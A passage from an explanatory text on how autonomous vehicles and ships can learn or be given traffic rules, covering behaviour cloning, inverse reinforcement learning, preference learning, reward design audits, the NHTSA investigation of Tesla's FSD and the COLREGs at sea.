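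There is some evidence that people judge single examples better than whole formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which participants decided whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often than people who judged whole formulas, but they had also studied temporal logic and had only two answers to choose from.

The tool has to show the right examples, though. For the ambulance formula, it might show a car that pulls over immediately, which satisfies the formula and looks fine. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating edge cases automatically, using the margins of signal temporal logic to find behaviour that only just complies. If the limit for pulling over were ten seconds, the tool would show a car that stops after 9.9 seconds. This seems promising because participants struggled to think of bad cases themselves, but neither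 study tested it.

Comparing rival formulas can also produce examples that expose an error, but only if at least one formula is right on the point in question. If every model translates "as quickly as conditions permit" as "eventually", comparing the formulas won't reveal the mistake. Saha and colleagues accept that all their generators can make the same mistake, though they found that the generators were all right much more often.

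A lawyer who watches the car stop after 9.9 seconds might reject this behaviour on a clear road but accept it in a traffic jam. The formula would then need a condition about traffic, because changing the ten seconds to another number would not fix it. The engineer would have to ask the lawyer about more examples to work out that condition.

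## Can a vehicle learn the rules from examples of driving?

Engineers can also skip the formula and train the car directly on examples of driving. In imitation learning, they record how people drive and train a system to reproduce it. These recordings, called demonstrations, replace a written specification. They can also under-specify the car's behaviour, because systems that reproduce the same recordings equally well may behave very differently on new roads.

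Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from examples of driving. Engineers divide recordings of human driving into moments and pair each scene with what the driver did next. A neural network receives a scene and assigns a probability to each possible action, such as braking gently while steering straight. The training program then adjusts the network so that the driver's choice becomes more probable. After millions of repetitions, the network predicts fairly well what a human driver would do, and the car takes the predicted action. The recordings don't include the drivers' reasons, so they don't distinguish a driver who slowed down for a sign from one who slowed down to look at a shop.

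### What recordings add to the written rules

A car approaching a red light at 50 km/h needs 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and 24 metres if it brakes at 4. Both are legal, but the harder braking is unpleasant for passengers and may surprise the driver behind. Recordings of human driving show how early people brake, and how much earlier they brake in the rain.

Recordings of driving also show how drivers negotiate gaps. Someone joining a busy road edges forward, watches whether the next car slows, and then goes or waits. The traffic code requires this driver to give way but describes none of these steps. In the case of the woman waiting at the kerb, enough recordings would show how far back drivers usually stop and how often they creep forward.

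If half the drivers in the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average path will steer straight into it. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early Waymo system that avoids this by giving a probability to every position the car might occupy next and picking the most probable one. But the car then does whatever was most common in the recordings, whether or not it was right.

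### Everyone does 65 in a 60 zone

Suppose every recorded driver drives at exactly 65 km/h on a road with a limit of 60. At least five rules fit these recordings, and they lead to different speeds elsewhere.

| Rule that fits the recordings | Speed in a 30 zone | Speed in a 60 zone where other cars do 50 and there is room to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Drive 5 above the limit | 35 | 65 |
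| Drive one twelfth above the limit | 32.5 | 65 |
| Match the surrounding traffic | Whatever others do | 50 |
| Stay within the limit (these drivers all broke it) | At most 30 | At most 60 |

More recordings could rule out some of these rules. If they showed everyone in a 30 zone driving at 35, the first and third rules would no longer fit. But no recording of ordinary driving can distinguish the second rule from the last, because "people should drive 5 above the limit" and "people often break the limit by 5" predict the same speeds. They differ only about what drivers ought to do, which an engineer has to learn from another source, such as the traffic code.

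A cloned network reproduces the 65 without explicitly choosing between these rules, and its speed in an unfamiliar zone depends on the rest of its training. The ChauffeurNet network received the speed limit of every lane as input, but its training included no penalty for exceeding the limit, so it would learn whatever relation between limits and speeds existed in the recordings. Bansal and colleagues suggest that engineers could restrict the network's output to trajectories within the limit. This method works for rules that already contain a number.

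Developers could delete every recording in which the driver broke the law, so that the car doesn't copy violations, but they would need a program to detect the violations, which brings back the formulas and their thresholds. Filtering with the motorway formulas of Maierhofer and colleagues would have removed nearly two thirds of the vehicles in the test data. A strict filter would also delete recordings of drivers who sensibly crossed a solid line to get round a broken-down van, so the car would have no example of how to do it. Recording only careful professional drivers is a better idea, since they presumably have fewer bad habits, but they cannot show the car how to handle situations they never encounter.

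### Where the recordings run out

Even a large collection of driving recordings can lack rare events. If something happens once in a million miles on average, a collection of 100,000 miles has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Good drivers make dangerous events even rarer by avoiding them. The ChauffeurNet recordings covered about 60 days of continuous driving and contained no collisions, so they gave the network no examples of what to avoid.

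Small errors cause a different problem. Suppose a cloned car at 50 km/h points one degree away from the direction of its lane. After four seconds it is almost a metre off course. The recorded drivers stayed near the middle of the lane, so the network has few examples of how to steer back to it. Its next action is therefore likely to be worse, which takes the car further from anything in the recordings.

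A network can also learn the wrong cue. ChauffeurNet's input included the car's own recent positions. In the recordings, drivers have usually begun to slow down before they stop at a stop sign, so a network can predict the stop from the slowing alone, without using the sign. This works well on recordings, but on the road the network's own output controls the car's speed. The network predicts a stop only after the car has begun to slow, so the car never slows and drives through every stop sign. Bansal and colleagues prevented this by hiding the past positions in half of the training examples.

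They then tested several versions of the system in simulation. All of them handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes. On harder tasks, with 20 variations each, imitation alone did badly:

- With a parked car at the side of the road, the purely imitative version hit it about half the time, and in some of the other cases it got stuck behind it.
- When the car started away from the centre of its lane, pointing in the wrong direction, it never recovered.

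To teach recovery, the team shifted the car in some recordings by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and added a smooth path back. They also penalised collisions and leaving the road, and turned off imitation training in a random half of the examples. The final version recovered every time. It hit the parked car in about 10% of cases, though some of those collisions may have been unavoidable at the starting speed.

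On 10,000 recorded examples, the purely imitative version's predictions were closer to what the human drivers did than the final version's, although it drove much worse. A developer who chose between the two by how well they matched the recordings would have chosen the worse version.

### Adding a penalty for crashes

Four years later, another Waymo team combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions in simulation and learns from a reward function. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their training objective has two parts:

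objective = expected total reward + λ × how probable the network makes the recorded actions

The number λ sets how much imitation counts. Where there are plenty of recordings, imitation and the reward both guide the network, and in unfamiliar situations it depends mainly on the reward. The car loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and loses more the closer it gets. At 40 centimetres from another vehicle, for example, the reward is −0.6.

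The table gives results for networks trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings. A "failure" means that the vehicle collided or left the road during a ten-second test.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
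| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination of imitation and rewards was clearly best in the hardest scenarios. Over all scenarios, imitation with practice in simulation did about as well and covered more distance. The reward-only system swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one case it slowed down inside a junction until another car hit it from behind. That collision needs some caution, because the other vehicles in the simulation replayed recorded movements and could not react.

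None of these figures measures whether the cars obeyed the law. A car that ran a red light and crossed an empty junction would count as a success. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 80 failures from the two best systems by type, and three involved running a red light. Another seven, all by the system trained with the reward, involved moving into the wrong lane or merging badly. The reward contained no traffic rules, so the network could learn them only from the recordings. The team lists adding traffic rules to the reward as future work.

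### Inferring what drivers want

Copying drivers' actions works poorly on a road unlike any in the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to find the reasons behind the actions. It assumes that drivers act roughly as if they were maximising some reward function, and searches for one that would explain their behaviour. The vehicle then uses that function to plan new trips. A driver who values arriving early and dislikes hard braking will act differently on a steep hill than on a flat road, but the same reward function can explain the driver's behaviour on both.

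The difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists, worked out exactly which ones do in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They considered a world with a finite number of states, where R lists the reward in each state. V is the total reward a driver can expect from each state by continuing to act as recorded, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

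V = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the recorded actions, and I is the identity matrix. If P_a holds the same probabilities for an alternative action a, the recorded behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

(P − P_a) V ≥ 0

The condition means that no alternative action leads to a better expected future. If the reward is zero everywhere, V is also zero, so both sides are equal and the condition holds whatever the driver did. A driver who gets nothing from any outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another, so stopping at red lights and driving through them are both "optimal". Any constant reward has the same effect.

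Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one that makes the recorded actions much better than the next-best alternatives while keeping the rewards small. Later methods often assume that drivers are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. This rules out the zero function, which would predict random driving. Both remedies are sensible, but they rely on assumptions about drivers that don't come from the recordings.

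The 65 km/h example shows what remains ambiguous. Suppose the learner assumes that drivers gain a points for each km/h of speed and, above the limit of 60, lose b times the square of the excess:

reward = a × v − b × (v − 60)²

If drivers choose the speed v that maximises av − b(v − 60)², where 60 is the speed limit, a is the weight they give to going faster and b is the weight they give to keeping to the limit, their best speed is v = 60 + a/(2b). If everyone drives at 65, a must be ten times b. The learner would conclude that drivers respect the limit but are in a hurry, and so compromise at 65. The function −(v − 65)² fits the same driving just as well and contains no speed limit.

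If the first function is right, it has a practical advantage over a cloned network, because an engineer can edit it. Doubling b lowers the speed to 62.5, and adding a hard limit lowers it to 60 without changing anything else. But the engineer had to decide in advance that speed and the limit were what mattered. Other evidence, such as which of two drives people prefer, can rule out some of the candidate functions.

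### Inferring what drivers avoid

Inverse constraint learning takes the driver's goal as known, such as arriving quickly and smoothly, and infers only what drivers avoid on the way. This suits traffic law, much of which consists of prohibitions.

The method compares the recordings with what a driver who had the same goal and no prohibitions would do. If crossing a solid line would often save time and nobody does it, a prohibition is a good explanation. One version uses probabilities to measure how good. Suppose ten routes are equally attractive and drivers only use six of them. Without a prohibition, each route has a probability of 1/10. If the other four are forbidden, each of the six has a probability of 1/6. Over 20 recorded trips, the recordings are therefore (10/6)²⁰, or about 27,000, times as probable with the prohibition as without it.

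The same calculation favours forbidding anything that drivers happened not to do. If a lawful manoeuvre, such as crossing the line to go round a broken-down van, is the right choice in only one trip out of a hundred, there is a 37% chance that 100 recordings will not contain it. The learner could then easily conclude that crossing the line is always forbidden.

Common violations cause the opposite error, an inferred rule that is too lax. Given the recordings from the 60 zone and a goal of arriving quickly, the method infers a speed limit of 65. If one driver does 72 and the method requires every demonstration to comply, the inferred limit rises to 72. A more tolerant method would treat a small share of drivers as offenders, but somebody has to choose that share, and no reasonable choice would recover the limit of 60, because every driver exceeded it.

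### Tesla's red lights

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), now an end-to-end system, may show some of these problems. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using it. NHTSA (2025) counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, and estimated that 2.88 million vehicles had the software. Because the supervising driver remains responsible for obeying the law, NHTSA is also examining whether drivers get enough warning to intervene.

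In most of the incidents, cars either entered junctions on a red light or moved into lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes happened after a car entered a junction on a red light, and at least some of these cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

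The traffic code has no gap here, since a red light means stop and stay stopped. The fault inside the cars is harder to identify. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that investigators inferred a faulty decision, reasoning that a car that had stopped must have detected the light. NHTSA's opening document does not include that inference, and a car might stop for a red light and then misread it as green. Some complaints alleged that the car displayed the wrong signal.

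Another possible explanation is that the software learned a shortcut like the one with stop signs. When a light turns green, the cars in the next lane usually start moving at the same time. A network could therefore learn to go when the cars beside it go, which would match nearly every recording. This would fail at a junction where the next lane has a green arrow while the car's own light is still red. This is only a hypothesis, because NHTSA has not described how Tesla trained the software, and the incidents don't show that imitation caused them.

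In a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state how the system classified each signal and whether it was right, and separately what the system planned to do. These answers would help locate the fault. If a car classified a red light as green, its perception failed. If it classified the light correctly and planned to go anyway, the fault was in what it had learned or in how Tesla's engineers had programmed it.

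The letter listed 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and it added violations at railway crossings. These crossings are a plausible weak point for a system that learns from examples, since few drivers meet a train on an ordinary trip. In August 2026 a car journalist reported having to brake manually when a Tesla with the newest version of FSD kept rolling towards a crossing with flashing lights and an approaching train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). This is one driver's account, though it includes dashcam video, and it doesn't show whether the system had detected the lights.

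By early September 2026 the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina. NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of FSD in March, but that one concerns how well the system handles poor visibility, which is mainly a matter of perception.

These reports do not show how often FSD breaks the law. Tesla says that its customers had driven more than ten billion miles with FSD by May 2026. Dividing that by about 80 reports gives one violation per 125 million miles. That rate is certainly far too low, because a driver who brakes in time has little reason to write to a regulator. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD each month, but calculating a meaningful rate would also require counting unreported violations.

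Tesla's driverless taxis face a complaint much like the 65 km/h example. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a file on a petition alleging that the cars exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA lists four reports and no crashes, for a fleet of about 1,000 cars. Lambert (2026) notes in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that videos from the service's launch in June 2025 had already shown cars above the limit. If the allegation is true, the cars may have missed the signs, used an outdated map, or learned their speed from drivers who don't slow down enough near schools. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

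## Can people's preferences settle what the rules leave open?

If every recorded driver does 65 km/h in a 60 zone, the recordings don't show whether people approve of that speed. To find out, researchers can use preference learning, in which they show people two drives through the same scene, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward function to the answers. Participants don't have to write a rule or drive well themselves.

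### From choices to a reward function

People disagree with one another and sometimes make careless choices, so the method works with probabilities. The usual assumption is called the Bradley-Terry model. If drive A has a reward of r_A and drive B has a reward of r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the two rewards are equal, people should choose A 50% of the time. That share rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1 and to 88% if it is higher by 2. A reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any set of demonstrations, but it implies an even split for every pair, so it fits people's choices badly when they agree on which option is better.

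Fitting a reward function means running the formula backwards. As *APReL* (2021) explains for a software library of such methods, a drive's reward usually depends on features that add up over the trip. For the car stuck behind a delivery van, suppose that

reward = −a × seconds over the line − b × seconds of delay

1. Researchers compare a car that crosses the line after 10 seconds, and spends 6 seconds over it, with a car that waits 300 seconds. If 88% of people prefer crossing, its reward must be higher by 2, so 290b − 6a = 2.
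2. They compare the same crossing with a car that waits only 20 seconds for the van to leave. If 27% prefer crossing, its reward must be lower by 1, so 10b − 6a = −1.
3. Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 0.18 and b ≈ 0.011. A second over the line is then as bad as about 17 seconds of delay, and the car should cross if waiting would take at least 103 seconds longer.

Real studies have far more comparisons than weights, and no weights fit all the answers exactly, so software searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In this example, the 103 seconds come from people's answers, whereas a rulebook's designer would have had to choose a threshold. But a designer still decided that only delay and time over the line mattered.

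### What a crowd of drivers preferred

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues tested how well people's preferences match a set of rules written by experts. The team, mostly from the driverless car company Motional, built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. On Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos and chose which showed the more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 judgements about 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

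People often agreed. In 45% of the pairs, more than nine in ten chose the same drive, but in 11% the split was 60 to 40 or closer.

The experts' rulebook had 14 rules in an order of priority that left some of them unranked, and its designers had no access to the crowd's judgements. The rulebook could not choose between the two drives in 118 pairs, so Helou and colleagues used a small learned decision tree for those. They compared this combination with models that learned entirely from the crowd. Every model received only the violations of the same 14 rules. The table gives the share of pairs where each model picked the drive that the crowd ranked higher.

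| Model | All pairs | Split of 60 to 40 or closer | More than nine in ten agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for undecided pairs | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Single decision tree | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The median participant agreed with the crowd's ranking 84.1% of the time. The logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of violations as the reward, did no better than the experts' priorities, within the margin of error. No model did much better than guessing on the closely split pairs, as expected, because the crowd had no clear preference to predict.

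The judgements were more useful for correcting individual rules. One rule required more distance from pedestrians on the pavement than the people judging thought necessary. In one pair, all 14 people rejected a lane change made to keep that distance. In another, 33 of 34 people preferred a slow car that came too close to pedestrians on the road to a much faster one, although the rulebook scored the faster car's violation as smaller. The team also noticed that its rulebook had no rule about giving way to a pedestrian on a crossing.

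Strict priority between rules failed in one case, which compared two drives. In the first, the vehicle crossed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. In the second, it stayed on the correct side but passed much too close to another vehicle on its right. Under the rulebook, the second drive ranked higher because keeping to the correct side had priority, but all 14 people chose the first.

In a more serious error, both learned models, the random forest and the logistic regression, chose hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle, although 29 of 34 people had chosen the opposite. The rulebook rules out this error because avoiding pedestrians is its top rule. Helou and colleagues say this arguably makes the rulebook better than the random forest, even though the random forest was more accurate. That seems right, because a few points of average accuracy matter little if the errors include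 hitting pedestrians.

### Tuning driving models on preferences

Researchers now use preferences to adjust driving models that have already learned by imitation. Many use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward function. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the formula, which amounts to the Bradley-Terry model with

r = β × log( probability of the path now / probability before tuning )

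Training raises the probability of preferred paths and lowers that of rejected ones. β controls how far the model may move from its initial version. Yang and colleagues warn that the method may achieve little if the pairs don't show a real trade-off, for example between comfort and safety.

Waymo published a dataset for this kind of work in *WOD-E2E* (2025). It contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. For some scenes, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model's "rater feedback score" depends on how closely its path matches the rated ones.

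Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, tuned a Waymo driving model on this dataset in several ways.

| Training | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 |
| Preference pairs chosen by an AI model | 7.44 |
| Imitation of the highest-rated path | 7.84 |
| Imitation, then pairs from human ratings | 8.01 |
| Imitation, then pairs chosen by an AI model | 8.16 |

The AI model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which picked the best of twelve paths in each scene. Xu and colleagues think its pairs worked better than the human ones because there were eleven per scene instead of three. They report no measure of collisions or broken rules. In one of their examples, a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing, and the tuned model moves on sooner than the cautious original. Human raters preferred this, but the score does not measure how often such a choice would go wrong.

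*Poutine* (2025) describes a model whose final training stage used 479 scenes rated by people. Its reward combined the raters' score with a check on the output's format, so it had no separate term for safety or traffic law. The score is an average over eleven categories of scene, as *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) notes, so a model can make up for bad driving in one category with good driving in another.

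Safety improved in an experiment that built it into the preference pairs. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, created these pairs without asking people to compare drives. The preferred paths were both safe and similar to what a human driver did, while the rejected paths looked human but scored badly for safety in a simulator. Training on these pairs raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 97.9 to 98.5 out of 100, and the score for staying on the drivable area from 97.3 to 98.1. On a separate test that counts a route as a success only if the car arrives in time without a traffic violation, the finished model succeeded on 31% of routes, which was slightly better than the best rival in the comparison but still a poor record of following the rules.

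Preferences can also push a model towards riskier driving. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) deliberately tuned a model to drive aggressively. Five professional annotators compared its paths with the original model's, without knowing which was which. In 75% of cases, they judged that the tuned model's path matched the aggressive style at least as well. In one scene, the original model stayed behind vulnerable road users, while the tuned one went round them in the opposite lane. Li and colleagues report a high score on a standard safety benchmark, but for a version trained without the aggressive data.

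### Whose preferences count

People who compare videos face no consequences if they choose a dangerous drive. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation, and their videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. The best remedy is to learn from people who are in the car. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a system that learns when a person takes over from the driving model on a real road. Someone who takes over has a stake in the outcome, but passengers also get frightened when a driver brakes later than they would, even if the driver has already seen the danger. Some takeovers will therefore correct driving that was safe.

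Raters also differ by place and habit. Someone who always drives at 65 in a 60 zone may well find 65 more reasonable than 60. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, fitted driving rewards to individual users and got a different result for each. Pooling the answers can hide such differences. If half the raters always want the car to overtake a cyclist and half always want it to stay behind, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both drives the same reward, as it would if no rater had a preference. A compromise in which the car drifted halfway into the next lane would satisfy neither group.

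Separate reward functions for each region or passenger would avoid this. They are a good solution for choices that affect only the passenger, such as how briskly the car pulls away from a light, but a bad one for following distance, because the driver in front shares the risk without having been asked.

The same problem arises when passengers' comfort competes with the safety of people outside. A passenger who rates a ride will remember the hard braking but may not have noticed the cyclist whom the car frightened. Developers can respond by ranking safety above anything learned from ratings, so that preferences only decide between paths that are equally safe. The simulator score that Shang and colleagues used does part of this by multiplication:

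score = collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

A path that scores zero for collisions scores zero overall, however comfortable it is. But coming dangerously close to someone takes away at most 5/12 of the score, which is as much as the car can gain by making progress.

Comparisons also provide little evidence about situations that nobody was shown. The scenes in the Reasonable Crowd study had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so its 40,560 judgements don't show how long to wait at a broken light. Waymo's collection of rare scenes is one way to address this. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) presents another, a program that generates several pairs of drives at a time, selecting those that should be most informative to compare. However, the program cannot generate comparisons involving floodwater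 if its simulator has none.

Some preferences described as human come partly from an AI model. *DriveCritic* (2025) presents an AI judge that picked the human-preferred path in 76% of pairs, while a standard rule-based score did worst of all the methods tested. According to *DriveJudge* (2026), which reuses some of these pairs, GPT-4 made the labels and people then checked them. *DriveJudge* also removed pairs without a clear preference. This makes the test cleaner, but developers would probably most need guidance on the pairs that were removed.

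### An audit of hand-written rewards

Developers can avoid raters by writing the reward function themselves, but the results have often been worse. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the reward function encouraged particular habits, such as staying in the middle of the lane, as well as good outcomes. One reward function penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

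The audit also compared the reward functions with human judgement. Almost anyone would rather a car stay parked than drive well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine of the functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total.

A second test measured how much risk each reward function accepts. It looks for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

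reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful 10 km trip and −90 for a crash. Driving then has the same expected reward as staying parked if the car crashes on one trip in ten, or about once every 95 km, and a higher expected reward if it crashes less often. Raising that threshold to 500,000 km between crashes would require a penalty of about 500,000.

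Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. All nine came from research, not from cars on sale, and one was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

The penalties are low because a system that still drives badly learns to stay parked if the penalty for crashing is too high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, or starting from a system that already drives well.

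Writing a better reward is still hard. If a car earns points in proportion to the distance covered, dropping every passenger off halfway scores the same as completing half the trips and cancelling the rest, though most commuters would prefer the second. Obeying the law is harder to score, because the penalties include fines, time in court and even prison, which have no common unit. Knox and colleagues consider converting everything to money. The US transport department, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The right balance also depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

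Both tests also work on learned rewards, and developers should use them there. The random forest that ranked hitting a pedestrian as the better outcome would have failed a simple comparison of this kind.

### A stated reward as evidence of intent

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accept that designers will leave things out. They treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it. Listeners make a similar inference when they hear "some of the apples are red" and conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

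"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps with only grass and dirt, and the reward function doesn't mention lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight in.

1. The program considers many possible true rewards, including some that penalise lava and some that don't.
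2. For each one, it calculates how well the behaviour produced by the stated reward would have scored on the test maps. The higher this score, the more probable it is that a designer with that true reward would have written the stated one.
3. The test maps had no lava, so rewards that differ only about lava remain equally probable.
4. On a new map, the program picks the route with the best worst case among the probable rewards.

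Suppose the short route across lava scores 10 if lava is harmless but −90 if it is not, while a detour scores 8 either way. The worst cases are −90 and 8, so the robot takes the detour.

In simulations where 5% of the new map was lava, this method reliably avoided it when the robot could identify each type of terrain directly. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted all terrain into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target, a perception failure that hides the evidence that the situation is new.

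These experiments did not involve driving, but the idea fits traffic rules well. Legislators wrote the ban on crossing a solid line for human drivers, who cross it anyway to get round a broken-down van. The lack of an exception is therefore only weak evidence that legislators wanted cars to wait behind the van. Like Fuller's approach, this goes beyond a rule's text to its purpose, but here the purpose is whatever the rule's author had in mind.

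However, planning for the worst case would probably keep the car behind the van. If some probable rewards forbid crossing and others allow it, waiting is the safer choice under most of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own robot, which avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one.

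They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to using this uncertainty well, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, which a program then combines into one. A designer could write one reward for a clear road and another for a road blocked by a van, without finding a single formula for both. But someone has to think of the van in advance, or the car has to recognise that the situation is new and ask while it waits.

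## Does the same gap appear outside driving?

The international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which countries agreed in 1972 and sailors call the COLREGs, tell navigators to act "in ample time" and with due regard to "good seamanship", but give no number for either. Language models have the same problem in a more general form, because their developers train and judge them with written principles that have to cover almost anything a person might ask.

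### Which ship gives way

The COLREGs assign duties according to how two ships meet. For ships under engine power there are three kinds of encounter:

- **Crossing.** The ship that has the other on its right gives way, normally by turning right. The other ship stands on, which means that it keeps its course and speed.
- **Head-on.** Both ships turn right.
- **Overtaking.** The ship coming up from behind gives way, on either side, and the ship in front stands on.

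The stand-on ship has to keep its course and speed, which makes its movements predictable and helps the give-way ship steer round it. But if the give-way ship does nothing, the stand-on ship eventually has to act itself, and the COLREGs do not specify the distance or time at which it must do so.

In 2021, Krasowski and Althoff, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, published what they believe is the first translation of these rules into temporal logic. With their numbers filled in, the crossing rule is roughly:

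always ( a crossing encounter begins and lasts 60 s → eventually[0, 120 s] (clear turn to the right) and eventually[60 s, 180 s] (encounter is over) )

The COLREGs define the sector behind a ship from which another ship counts as overtaking, but Krasowski and Althoff had to choose most of the other values, using the regulations and expert knowledge.

| Term | Value they chose |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision | The ships would collide within 7 minutes if neither changed course or speed |
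| Time to decide that the encounter will persist | 60 seconds |
| Time to make the turn after that | 60 seconds |
| A turn that the other ship will notice | At least 20 degrees |
| Keeping course | Turning by less than 10 degrees |
| Meeting head-on | Within 5 degrees of opposite courses |

The times are in effect an interpretation of "ample time". Suppose two ships are crossing at right angles, each at 15 knots, or 7.7 metres per second. They approach each other at 7.7 × √2, or about 10.9 metres per second, so seven minutes before a collision they are roughly 4,600 metres apart. Halving the seven minutes would let the give-way ship wait until the distance was 2,300 metres. Krasowski and Althoff think their setting may be too cautious near the coast, where ships pass closer together. As with "sufficient distance" on the road, no single number suits every situation. Their formulas also contain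 no term for good seamanship.

They tested the formulas on the recorded tracks of almost 1,300 ships in three areas off the US coast. On average, 98% of the ships kept every rule, whereas only 37% of the vehicles on German motorways kept all the formal rules in the tests by Maierhofer and colleagues. Ships on the open sea have plenty of room, which probably explains much of the difference. But a ship that never has to give way also satisfies an "if … then" formula. When the same researchers later searched traffic from the same areas and month for ships that crossed paths and came within five kilometres of each other, they found only 49 critical encounters. The 98% is therefore weak evidence about how navigators behave when the rules require them to act.

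### Three ships, and the last minute

The COLREGs' rules for encounters apply to pairs of ships, and with three ships they can contradict each other. Suppose a ship is being overtaken while another approaches from its right. It must keep its course for the overtaking ship but turn for the crossing one, and the COLREGs do not specify how to resolve this conflict. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, conclude that nobody can formally verify a ship's behaviour in such encounters until regulators fill the gap. (In the 2021 paper's version of this example, the third ship comes from the left, but by that paper's own rules the overtaken ship would then keep its course for both.)

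The duty to act at the last minute is also incomplete. In 2021 the two researchers considered it too poorly specified to formalise. Three years later they wrote a formula in which the duty begins when the other ship could reach the stand-on ship's path within three minutes. They also ranked the rules in a rulebook, with the emergency rule at the top, the give-way rules equal in the middle and the duty to stand on at the bottom.

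Krasowski and Althoff still had to decide what the ship should do in an emergency, because the COLREGs do not define how to minimise the risk of a collision. Their controller normally steers behind the other ship. It turns 90 degrees instead if the other ship is coming almost straight at it, and may speed up if the other ship is approaching from behind. These manoeuvres are sensible, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that any of them minimises the risk, because there is no formal definition to check them against.

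### Training a ship to follow the rules

The 2024 paper also tested whether a network could learn to navigate by these formulas through reinforcement learning in simulated encounters with one other ship. One version had no reward for following the COLREGs, and another had a penalty meant to encourage compliance. For a third, software checked the 48 ordinary combinations of acceleration and turning before each decision and let the network choose only from those that complied. The researchers also added this check to the penalised network after training.

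| Training | Reached the destination | Collided | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for following the rules | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Penalty to encourage compliance | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
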